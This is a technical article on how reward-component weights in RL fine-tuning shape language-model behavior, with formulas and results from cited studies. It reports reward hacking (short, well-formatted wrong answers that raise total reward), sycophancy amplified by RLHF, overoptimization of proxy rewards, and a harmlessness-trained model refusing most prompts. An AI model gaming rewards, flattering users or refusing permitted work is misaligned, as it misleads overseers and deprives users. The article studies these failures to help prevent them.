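r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response y. Since r(y) equals β · log(exp(r(y)/β)), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

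−β · log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))

The quantity that divides π(y) doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum Z, and define π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does. The objective then becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The policy can't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best policy is therefore π\*, or

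π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) derives this and many related results from the fact that KL divergence can't be negative. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula by setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1.

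The table applies the formula to the original three answers, with C back at 0.6 on both components. It uses a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer the same probability.

| w | A | B | C | Best answer without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.37 | B |
| 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 | C |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | C |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 | A |

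The flat stretch and the jump have both disappeared. A becomes more likely at every step, even from 0.45 to 0.55, where the best answer without a penalty stays the same. C becomes more likely and then less likely. Only the rewarded component is sure to move in one direction, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a behavior that grew after one increase in a weight will grow after the next.

### The covariance rule

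The formula also gives the size of a small change. Its logarithm is

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + (w1·r1(y) + … + wn·rn(y)) / β − log Z

When weight k rises slightly, the first term stays the same and the second grows at a rate of r_k(y)/β. The last term, log Z, grows at the policy's average of r_k divided by β. The log-probability of each response therefore changes at a rate of

(r_k(y) − average of r_k) / β

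Responses that score above the policy's average on the component become more likely, and those below the average become less likely. To forecast a behavior b, multiply each response's change in probability by its value of b and add up the results:

**change in average b per unit of weight k = Cov(b, r_k) / β**

Here b can be any measurable property of a response, such as its length, whether it refuses the request, or whether it mentions goblins. The forecaster needs β and a sample of responses from the policy trained at the current weights, with each response's score on component k and its value of b.

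The forecaster has to compute the covariance separately for each prompt and then average it over prompts, because pooling all the responses can give the wrong sign. Suppose longer answers are more often correct on every prompt, but hard prompts get longer and less accurate answers than easy ones. The pooled data could then show a negative covariance between length and correctness, even though a heavier weight on correctness would make answers longer.

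If b is the component itself, the covariance is the component's variance, which is never negative. This recovers the earlier guarantee and also gives the size of the change. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) uses the same fact for image generators, where the average reward rises with steering strength at a rate equal to the reward's variance.

The rule also shows how two components can improve together. If responses that score well on the first tend to score well on the second, the covariance is positive, and a heavier weight on either one raises both averages by making it worthwhile to move further from the reference model.

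For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance has a simpler form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of a small shift depends on whether responses with the behavior have a higher average reward than responses without it. For a single component, the rule becomes

p(1 − p) · (average r_k with the behavior − average r_k without it) / β

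where p is how often the behavior occurs. A behavior that is almost universal or almost absent therefore moves little at first, even if the reward strongly favors one side.

### Testing the rule on the three answers

If the weights are w and 1 − w, raising w also lowers the second weight, so the rule uses r1 − r2 in place of r_k. This difference is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. At w = 0.55, the policy's average difference is 0.33 − 0.12, or 0.21. The covariance for "the answer is A" is 0.33 × (1 − 0.21), or about 0.26. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives 2.6 per unit of w, so raising w by 0.1 should raise A's probability by 0.26.

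| Answer | Probability at w = 0.55 | Predicted at w = 0.65 | Exact at w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The forecast is excellent for A, impossible for B, and only fair for C. The rule extends the current rate of change in a straight line, but the real curve bends, so the rule is reliable only when the change in weight times the component's typical spread is much smaller than β. A change of 0.1 with a β of 0.1 is already near the limit.

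For larger changes, the forecaster can return to the exact formula. To get the new optimum, multiply each response's probability under the old optimum by exp(Δ·(r1 − r2)/β), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, this multiplies A by 2.72, B by 0.37 and C by 1 before rescaling, which gives the exact column. The same calculation works on a sample of logged responses, but when Δ/β is large, a few responses carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

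The forecast also depends on which model the forecaster samples responses from. The reference model gives the three answers equal probability, so its average difference is zero and the covariance for C is zero too. A forecaster who sampled from the reference model would therefore predict no change in C, but C falls from 0.55 to 0.37.

### How well the predicted direction holds up

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the shift for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher average reward.

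They then took an ordinary instruction-tuned model, sampled N responses to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger N produced more sycophancy on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less on prompts where correction had scored higher.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Choosing the best of N responses selects for high reward without training the model, and the test didn't change any reward weights. The same reward produced the forecast and selected the responses, so agreement was likely, but it wasn't guaranteed because the forecast was based on responses that a different model wrote to specification. The test supports the predicted direction of the shift but gives no evidence about its size.

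Under strong optimization, a behavior can shift in the opposite direction from what its average reward suggests. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behavior's total change from the reference model depends on its covariance with exp(r/β), which gives great weight to rare responses with very high rewards. Sycophantic answers could become more common despite having a lower average reward than corrections, if the few highest-scoring answers were sycophantic. A forecaster should therefore look at the top of the reward distribution as well as the average.

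### Choosing a weight that cancels a side effect

Developers can also use the covariance rule to choose a penalty weight. If a reward has a positive covariance with an unwanted behavior, they can add a penalty on the behavior, weighted so that the combined reward has zero covariance with it. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) derives this weight as the covariance between the behavior and the reward, divided by the variance of the behavior. Subtracting the penalty leaves the part of the reward that is uncorrelated with the behavior.

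Suppose a developer sets w to 0.65 but wants A to stay at its reference probability of one third. Dividing the reward's covariance with A under the reference model (0.039) by the variance of A (0.222) gives a penalty of 0.175, which is too large and cuts A's probability to 0.21. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula, which multiplies β by the log of the ratio between the average exp(r/β) of responses with the behavior and that of responses without it. The exact penalty here is 0.111, which returns A to one third. Their mitigation is theoretical, and they point out that a policy trained against an automatic detector of agreement may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

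### Scaling every reward, and very small values of β

The formula contains the reward only as r/β, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the equivalent result that scaling the rewards and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The weights divided by β therefore determine the optimum. In the example, A has a probability of 0.21 when both weights are 0.5. Doubling only the first weight raises this probability to 0.73. Using weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which have the same 2:1 ratio but keep the original sum, raises it to 0.65.

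β is often far below 0.1. Xu trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001, at which a reward difference of 0.001 multiplies the odds between two responses by e, or about 2.7. Because GRPO divides by the group's spread σ_R, the rule should use roughly β·σ_R in place of β. If σ_R is 0.3, a coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.0003. For a yes/no component, the straight-line forecast would then fail for weight changes much larger than a few ten-thousandths. The conversion is approximate because σ_R also changes during training.

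For such runs, and for the many that use no KL penalty, the covariance is more useful for direction than for size. One way around the problem is to ask how much a behavior changes for each point gained on the component. Dividing the rule for b by the rule for r_k cancels β:

change in b ≈ (Cov(b, r_k) / Var(r_k)) · change in r_k

A forecaster who can guess from earlier runs how much the component will improve can then estimate the side effects, though the estimate depends on the accuracy of that guess. In the three-answer example, given the true rise in the average of r1 − r2, this method predicts that A will rise by 0.23, and A actually rises by 0.27.

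### Jumps and ties in *The Policy Cliff*

In July 2025, Xu studied these jumps for any change in the reward. Reweighting is a special case, because changing weight k by Δ changes each response's reward by Δ·r_k. The analysis treats each token as an action, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

The best achievable value changes smoothly as the rewards change. If no single reward changes by more than some amount, no action's optimal value changes by more than that amount divided by 1 − γ. In the three-answer example without a KL penalty, the best total rises only from 0.60 to 0.61 as w moves from 0.59 to 0.61, even though the answer changes completely. A chart of total reward could therefore show little change while behavior shifts.

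The policy has no such guarantee where actions tie, because an arbitrarily small bonus can make any one of them the only optimal choice. By Xu's proof, if the policy chose evenly among m tied actions, breaking the tie moves (m − 1)/m of the probability to the favored action, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

Reweighting can break fewer ties than this proof allows, because it separates tied responses only if they differ on the component whose weight changes. Two paraphrases with the same score on every component stay tied under any weights. Breaking a tie is also often harmless, since switching between two equally good phrasings changes the policy but nothing a user would care about. The switches that matter are between responses with nearly equal totals but different component scores, like A and C near w = 0.6.

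Sharp switches may also be fairly rare. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) say that changing the reward usually changes the optimal policy only slightly, with abrupt changes at only a few points. Their experiments used simulated robots and games, so this is weak evidence about language models, where close ties are probably more common.

Entropy regularization removes the jumps, and Xu also gives a limit on the change that remains. With an entropy bonus of strength α, the share of probability that moves at any step is at most

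(largest change in any reward) / (2α(1 − γ))

In the three-answer example, a whole answer is one action, so γ can be zero, and the reference probabilities are equal, so the KL penalty also acts as an entropy bonus. Raising w from 0.55 to 0.65 changes no reward by more than 0.1, so with α at 0.1 the limit on the share that moves is 0.5. The actual share is 0.27. With α at 0.001 the limit would be 50, which rules nothing out because a share can't exceed 1, so a continuous change can still be extremely steep.

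The smoothed policy still gives some probability to responses that score slightly below the best, and Xu warns that these may include subtly flawed or fabricated content that the reward penalizes too little.

### What happens to behavior that the reward ignores

If many responses tie for the highest reward, the reward alone doesn't determine which ones the model will prefer. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that for a yes/no reward without a KL penalty, infinitely many policies are optimal, from one that repeats a single correct answer to one that uses them all. With a KL penalty, as its weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the one of these policies that keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers and never gives incorrect ones.

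This implies that the rate of a behavior that no component measures should approach its rate among the reference model's correct responses. Xu reproduces results from Fu and colleagues that can illustrate this. Training Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 13.59% to 28.39%, while the share of responses that satisfied all the user's constraints fell from 15.95% to 10.48%.

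Xu attributes the fall in compliance to a reward that left out instruction-following. That omission explains why nothing prevented the fall, but not why compliance fell rather than rose. Under the covariance rule, compliance should fall only if correct responses complied less often than wrong ones on the same prompts. Anyone with the original model could check this before training.

### The perturbation experiment

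Xu also ran a direct test on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text and is far larger than most models tested in this field. Training used safety, human-values, and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each type. The model wrote eight responses per prompt and trained on the data once.

The experiment compared three runs:

| Run | Safety reward model | Training prompts |
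|---|---|---|
| Model-1 | original | full set |
| Model-2 | slightly modified | same as Model-1 |
| Model-3 | original | about 200 ambiguous prompts removed |

Human annotators had found the removed prompts hard to classify as unsafe or normal. On safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data, Xu reports significant and widespread differences between Model-1 and Model-2, and a large difference between Model-1 and Model-3. Xu interprets both results as evidence that small changes can push a policy into a different state.

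The experiment shows at most that behavior is sensitive to changes in the reward. Demonstrating a jump would require a series of ever smaller reward changes that each still shift behavior substantially. This experiment made only one change, of unstated size, so a steep but continuous response could also have produced its result. Its runs also included a KL penalty, under which the exact optimum changes continuously with the reward.

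Even the sensitivity is uncertain, because the paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. Removing only 200 prompts also made a large difference, which could mean that any two runs of this set-up would differ noticeably. Xu acknowledges that training noise can make runs vary and that the theory lacks systematic quantitative tests. The experiment also changed a reward model rather than a weight. A more informative test would train at at least five closely spaced values of one weight, with several seeds at each.

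### What the theory assumes

All of these forecasts assume that training reaches the optimum. Without this, the guarantee that a component can't fall when its weight rises weakens quickly. If each of two runs ends within ε of the best achievable objective, a component can fall by as much as 2ε/Δ after its weight rises by Δ. With an ε of 0.01, a component whose weight rose by 0.1 could drop by as much as 0.2, while one whose weight rose by 1 could drop by at most 0.02. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small weight increases. Researchers have measured components falling after their weights rose.

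The KL formula and the covariance rule also assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to answer one prompt briefly can shorten its answers to others. Dymetman shows that when the network cannot represent the exact optimum, maximizing the objective means finding the policy it can represent that has the smallest KL divergence from that optimum. This policy may still be quite different from the optimum.

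In an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, Dymetman compares a policy that is 93% valid and close to the reference model's proportions with one that is 98% valid but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, even though the ideal optimum would keep all three valid outputs in use.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of variety to maximizing average reward, an effect that a KL penalty only counteracts. If so, forecasts from the exact formula will tend to overestimate how varied a trained model's responses remain, especially when β is small.

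## When training does not follow the weights

The rules in the previous section assume that training reaches the optimum. Real runs often stop short of it, and the order in which a model learns things affects where they stop. To check whether a run missed its optimum, a developer can score the resulting policy with the run's own weights and look for another policy, trained from the same model, that scores higher. If there isn't one, the training may have worked, and the weights may have favored behavior the developer didn't want. Either way, changing a weight may have little effect.

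### Models learn the easy components first

Without normalization, the factor p(1 − p) from the covariance rule also slows early training, at least when a single parameter sets the odds. The factor is 0.25 for a yes/no component that the model satisfies half the time and about 0.02 for one it satisfies 2% of the time. The harder component would need about 13 times the weight to get an equal initial gradient. About 72% of groups of 16 samples would also contain no success on that component and so give no signal for it.

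Training curves show that models learn some rewards much faster than others. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics, and it earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps while its correctness reward dropped. In *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to grade answers by writing out a panel discussion, the format reward leveled off at around 50 steps while the other three kept improving. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one objective at a time. Its responses were shortest at about step 165 and clearest after step 240.

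It isn't always obvious which component is easier to learn. In the tool-calling runs of *SAW*, correctness leveled off at steps 25–30, when the format reward had barely begun to rise. A developer who stopped at step 25 would probably get badly formatted output even after doubling the format weight, while one who trained for longer might find that doubling it made no difference. A forecast therefore has to include the number of training steps, and starting success rates are a better guide than intuition to the order in which the model will learn the components.

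A finished component can also interfere with an unfinished one. In a four-response example from *SAW*, one component is nearly perfect and varies by about 0.03 at random, while the other has just begun to vary, with one response scoring 0.04 on it. Under GRPO, the random variation can exactly cancel that response's lead and give the highest advantage, 1.63, to a response that was only lucky on the first component. In a similar example under GDPO, random differences of 0.05 become 1.41, nearly the size of the real signal.

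### A shortcut that raises the total

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, each scored from 0 to 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By then, most answers were short, well formatted and wrong. Few groups then contained a correct answer to reinforce, which made recovery difficult.

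Format and length together gained 0.696 in those steps, and accuracy lost 0.168. The accuracy weight would have had to be more than 4.1 times the other two to make the change unprofitable. Yuan and colleagues also tried a fixed ratio of two to one. These are average scores on three benchmarks, out of 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed weights of 1, 1 and 1 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
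| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

As a forecaster would have expected, putting more weight on accuracy raised accuracy, but only to 10 points below the untrained model's. Format and length also improved, although their weights had fallen by a quarter. The run with unequal weights did better on all three scores, so its total was also higher under equal weights. The equal-weight run had therefore missed a better policy that the same model could reach.

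The effect also depended on the starting model and the algorithm. Equal weights raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a weaker model, from 8.5 to 15.9. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, equal weights produced format scores of 94 under GRPO, 86 under GDPO and 53 under PPO. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to help estimate advantages.

### Conflicting gradients

Each component has its own gradient, the direction in the model's parameters that would raise that component fastest. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists interference between these gradients among the weaknesses of a weighted sum. A small step along w1·g1 + w2·g2 changes the first component at a rate of

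w1·|g1|² + w2·(g1 · g2)

Suppose the gradients have lengths of 1 and 3 and point 120 degrees apart, so that g1 · g2 is −1.5. With equal weights, the first component changes at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It gets worse despite its positive weight, and would improve only if its weight were more than 1.5 times the other component's.

The gradients of reward components can conflict even when training is succeeding. At an optimum of the weighted sum, the weighted gradients cancel, so with two components they point in opposite directions. Before training reaches that optimum, the reward from a component with a small gradient can fall for many steps, and it stays lower if the run ends soon afterwards.

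Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict strongly. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone changed the scores to 9.52 and −11.77. Training on harmlessness alone changed them to −7.21 and 13.05, because the model refused most prompts.

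### The experiment on length weights

Liu and colleagues directly tested whether a model's behavior follows the reward weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps on competition mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four length weights. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. "Over" is the percentage of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

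| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4 | 85.6 | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| 1.0 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 54.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 54.7 | 3.9 |

Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly affected how often responses exceeded the length limit. The rate fell slightly when the weight dropped from 0.75 to 0.5, the opposite of what one would expect, and rose clearly only at 0.25. On MATH, an easier benchmark, GRPO's rate stayed between 0.3% and 0.6% at every weight.

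The reversal is too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each, so GRPO's first three rates correspond to about 10, 12 and 11 responses out of 480. GRPO's accuracy did rise with each reduction in the weight, by 3.1 points in total. This could be a real effect of the weight, but the paper gives only one accuracy figure per setting.

Liu and colleagues conclude that when one objective is much easier than another, the weights must differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. But their next experiment suggests another explanation.

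### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

They changed the length reward so that a response earned it only if its answer was also correct. With a length weight of w, the four kinds of response earn:

| Response | Original reward | Conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward with w at 1, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. More generally, suppose short reasoning solves a problem with probability p_short and long reasoning with probability p_long. Under the original reward, long reasoning earns more on average only if

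p_long − p_short > w

Even at the lowest weight tested, thinking for longer would have to raise the success rate by more than 25 percentage points. Under the conditional reward, the requirement is

p_long / p_short > 1 + w

On a hard problem where long reasoning raises the success rate from 10% to 25%, short reasoning earns more at all four weights under the original reward, while long reasoning does under the conditional reward. If long reasoning instead raises the rate from 50% to 70%, it still never earns more under the original reward, but under the conditional reward it earns more at a weight of 0.25 and not at 0.5. Under the conditional reward, each cut in the weight can therefore change the best strategy on some problems, which would make the effects of cutting it steadier.

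The conditional reward also avoids one case of the cancellation described earlier. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, the original reward makes GRPO shorten the answers just as strongly at a weight of 0.25 as at 1.0, while the conditional reward gives no signal. (When every answer is right, the weight cancels under both rewards.)

The AIME results with the conditional reward were:

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over |
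|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 57.7 | 32.8 |

Under GRPO, each cut now adds between 5 and 10 points to the over-length rate. Under GDPO, the rate rises by almost 20 points at the first cut and then barely changes. On MATH, both methods' rates rise at every cut. The direction of the effect became more reliable, but extrapolating from GDPO's first cut on AIME would have badly overestimated the effect of the next two.

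Conditioning the brevity reward on correctness takes w points away from every short wrong answer. A short correct answer then scores 1 + w more than a short wrong one, instead of 1 more, so lowering w reduces the reward for correctness as well as the reward for brevity. With w still at 1.0, conditioning raised GRPO's over-length rate from 2.1% to 29.2%. Results from one version of the reward are therefore a poor basis for predicting results from the other.

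The conditional runs also help check whether the original runs missed their optimum. At a length weight of 0.25, the original GRPO model averages 0.533 + 0.25 × 0.951, or 0.77, per AIME response under the original reward. The conditional model averages 0.69 under that reward. Its longer answers raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points but broke the length limit 46 percentage points more often, which increases the total reward only if the length weight is below about 0.08. For GDPO, the threshold is about 0.10.

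By this measure the original training followed its weights quite well, and all four weights were in a flat range where short answers were best. The threshold is approximate because training cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, while the evaluation allowed 32,000. A run at a weight of 0.05 would be a good test. If over-length responses stayed rare, the difference in difficulty would be the better explanation.

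### Other reweightings with weak or unwanted effects

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with fixed weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their efficiency-focused setting triples the weight on conciseness relative to accuracy, compared with their accuracy-focused setting. Under GRPO, this change slightly lengthened the average response, from 831 to 842 tokens, and hardly affected accuracy. In another set of runs, with a constant learning rate instead of a decaying one, the same change shortened the average from 701 to 650. The training settings therefore affected length more than the weights did. Under RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others, the average length fell further, from 1,100 to 824. These figures are averages over several saved versions of each model.

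In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. The reward combined scores for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description, weighted either equally or with one score counting three times as much as each of the others. Equal weights worked best. Giving one score more weight did not improve that score and sometimes led the model to produce only a narrow range of poor diagrams.

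The penalty for invalid diagrams may explain part of this. A diagram that scores 0.9 on syntax and 0.7 and 0.5 on the other two measures gets a reward of 0.70 under equal weights and 0.78 when syntax counts triple. An invalid diagram gets −1 in most settings. In any group containing an invalid diagram, the gap of about 1.7 between valid and invalid diagrams matters far more than the 0.08 that the new weights add. This might explain why the model responded weakly to the weights, but it doesn't explain why quality collapsed.

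Larger weight changes affect behavior more dependably. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for bug-free code to a coding run, in effect raising its weight from 0 to 1, the share of programs with bugs fell on all four benchmarks under both GRPO and GDPO.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Several methods try to correct these imbalances by changing the weights during training. Lu and colleagues compute a gradient for each reward component at every step. They raise a component's weight when its gradient is large and points the same way as the others, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. In their run, the weight on conciseness soon fell from about 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference was added to the weight on accuracy. Under GRPO, the resulting models matched the best fixed-weight accuracy, 83.6%, with responses of 650 tokens instead of 831 to 861. The method was less effective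 on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, whose accuracy fell whenever their responses got shorter.

*SAW* (June 2026) sets each weight in proportion to the component's standard deviation divided by its average over the batch. For a yes/no component with success rate p, this ratio is √((1 − p)/p), which is 4.4 at a 5% success rate, 1 at 50% and 0.23 at 95%. A component therefore loses weight as its success rate rises. The gains were mostly small. Tool-calling accuracy rose from 32.55% to 33.53% with GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 36.27% to 36.35% at 3 billion. Summary scores rose from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20. The method adds less than 3% to training time, while the gradient method of Lu and colleagues added 159–189% in the same tests.

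Li, Zhang and colleagues adjust the gradients directly. They build on multiple-gradient descent, an older method that finds the mix of gradients that improves every component at the same rate. In the earlier example with gradients of lengths 1 and 3, that method puts 81% of the weight on the shorter one. Such a weighting can slow a component that still has much room to improve, so they first divide each gradient by its length. This raised harmlessness from 5.94 to 7.92 and helpfulness from 7.34 to 7.48. Another version lets the user weight the rescaled gradients. It mostly beat an ordinary weighted sum of rewards when the preferences were fairly balanced (0.4 and 0.6), but did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

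Yuan and colleagues' method, AMRP, raises the weight of any reward component that has a low score, varies a lot or has stopped improving. It reached an average accuracy of 60.7 on the mathematics benchmarks, against 37.5 with equal fixed weights, but its format and length scores were only about 70 each. With equal weights, the three scores add up to 200 for AMRP and 226 for the fixed-weight run. Most people would prefer AMRP's trade-off in a mathematics model, but it did worse on the original objective.

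### Whether moving weights are easier to forecast

These methods could make forecasting easier in one respect, because they reduce the risk that an easy component dominates training. Some also remove the effect of arbitrary units. A developer using *SAW* can still set priorities by multiplying each adaptive weight by a fixed one.

When the weights change during training, a forecaster has to predict how they will change, which depends on how the model learns. In the run by Lu and colleagues, conciseness ended with a lower weight than in any of the fixed-weight settings, yet the responses were shorter. Someone who knew only the final weights would have predicted longer responses.

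The developer's own weights may also have little influence. When Yuan and colleagues built a two-to-one preference for accuracy into AMRP for the whole run, average accuracy was 60.2, compared with 60.7 without the preference. Format and length barely changed either. The effect of a new preference is therefore easy to forecast, because there is hardly any.

Another of their runs, which used the two-to-one preference only as the starting weights, suggests how noisy such comparisons are. By default, AMRP recalculates its weights from the training scores after every step, so the starting weights should affect only the first update. Yet average accuracy was 57.4, 3.3 points lower than with equal starting weights. Most of that gap is probably due to chance, and removing any one of AMRP's three signals made a difference of similar size.

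The same rule for adjusting weights can produce very different results with different algorithms. Yuan and colleagues tested a rule that gives more weight to whichever component scores lowest, and average format scores were 99.6 with GDPO and 2.4 with PPO.

On this evidence, reward weights that change during training are better for improving a model than for making its behavior predictable. A useful control would record how the weights change in one run and replay those changes as a fixed schedule in another run with a different random seed. If the results matched, developers could forecast from the schedule, and they would know that the path of the weights mattered more than the continual adjustment.

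### Signs in the training curves

The total reward is the least informative curve, because it can rise while the most important component falls, as it did in the run by Yuan and colleagues. Developers should plot each component separately and count how often each combination of scores occurs. In that run, the counts would have shown a growing share of responses that were wrong but short and well formatted. Average response length also dropped sharply.

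If a reward component reaches its maximum early, a modest cut in its weight will probably have little visible effect. Averages can still hide changes at that stage. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO run by Liu and colleagues, the length reward stayed almost perfect, but after about 400 steps the longest response in each batch grew sharply and correctness began to fall.

When two runs with different reward weights produce nearly identical curves, the developer can score both models under both sets of weights. Each model should score at least as high as the other under the weights it was trained with. If one model scores higher under both sets, the other run missed its optimum, and longer training or a different algorithm may help. If each model scores higher under its own weights, or they tie, the weights may be in a range where changing them has little effect on behavior, and the next trial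 should use a much larger change.

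## Finding where a combined reward stops tracking quality

Training can increase the combined reward as intended and still produce a worse model, because the reward components are only proxies for what the developer wants. Lambert describes a reward model's score as at best correlated with how well the finished model performs. Some policies have learned to write long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and others have learned to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. A heavier weight on helpfulness may therefore raise the helpfulness score, as predicted, without making the answers more helpful.

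Often quality improves at first, then levels off and falls while the measured reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

### The gold reward model experiment

Tracking the decline takes many quality ratings, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy on a proxy's score alone while tracking the gold score.

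The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form by experiment, and it probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

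Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. It returns to zero at e times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a run that peaks at step 1,000 would be back to zero gain at about step 2,700.

The height of the peak is easier to predict than its position. With a at 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 but moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20. A small error in b could therefore lead a developer to stop much too early or too late.

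The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, so small trial runs may help to locate the peak for a larger policy. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so its effect on that score was the same as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

### What later work changed

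The rise and fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites Khalaf and colleagues, who analyzed methods that select among a model's responses and found that quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions. A proxy that scores every response 2 points too high does no harm, because it still ranks the responses correctly.

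The true reward may also have no peak. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy reward for surface features such as citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This is an extreme case, since surface features are weak evidence of whether a legal answer is right.

Avoiding a separate reward model does not solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on comparisons.

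More data postpones the decline, but with strongly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is uncertain. Aouad et al. also selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy.

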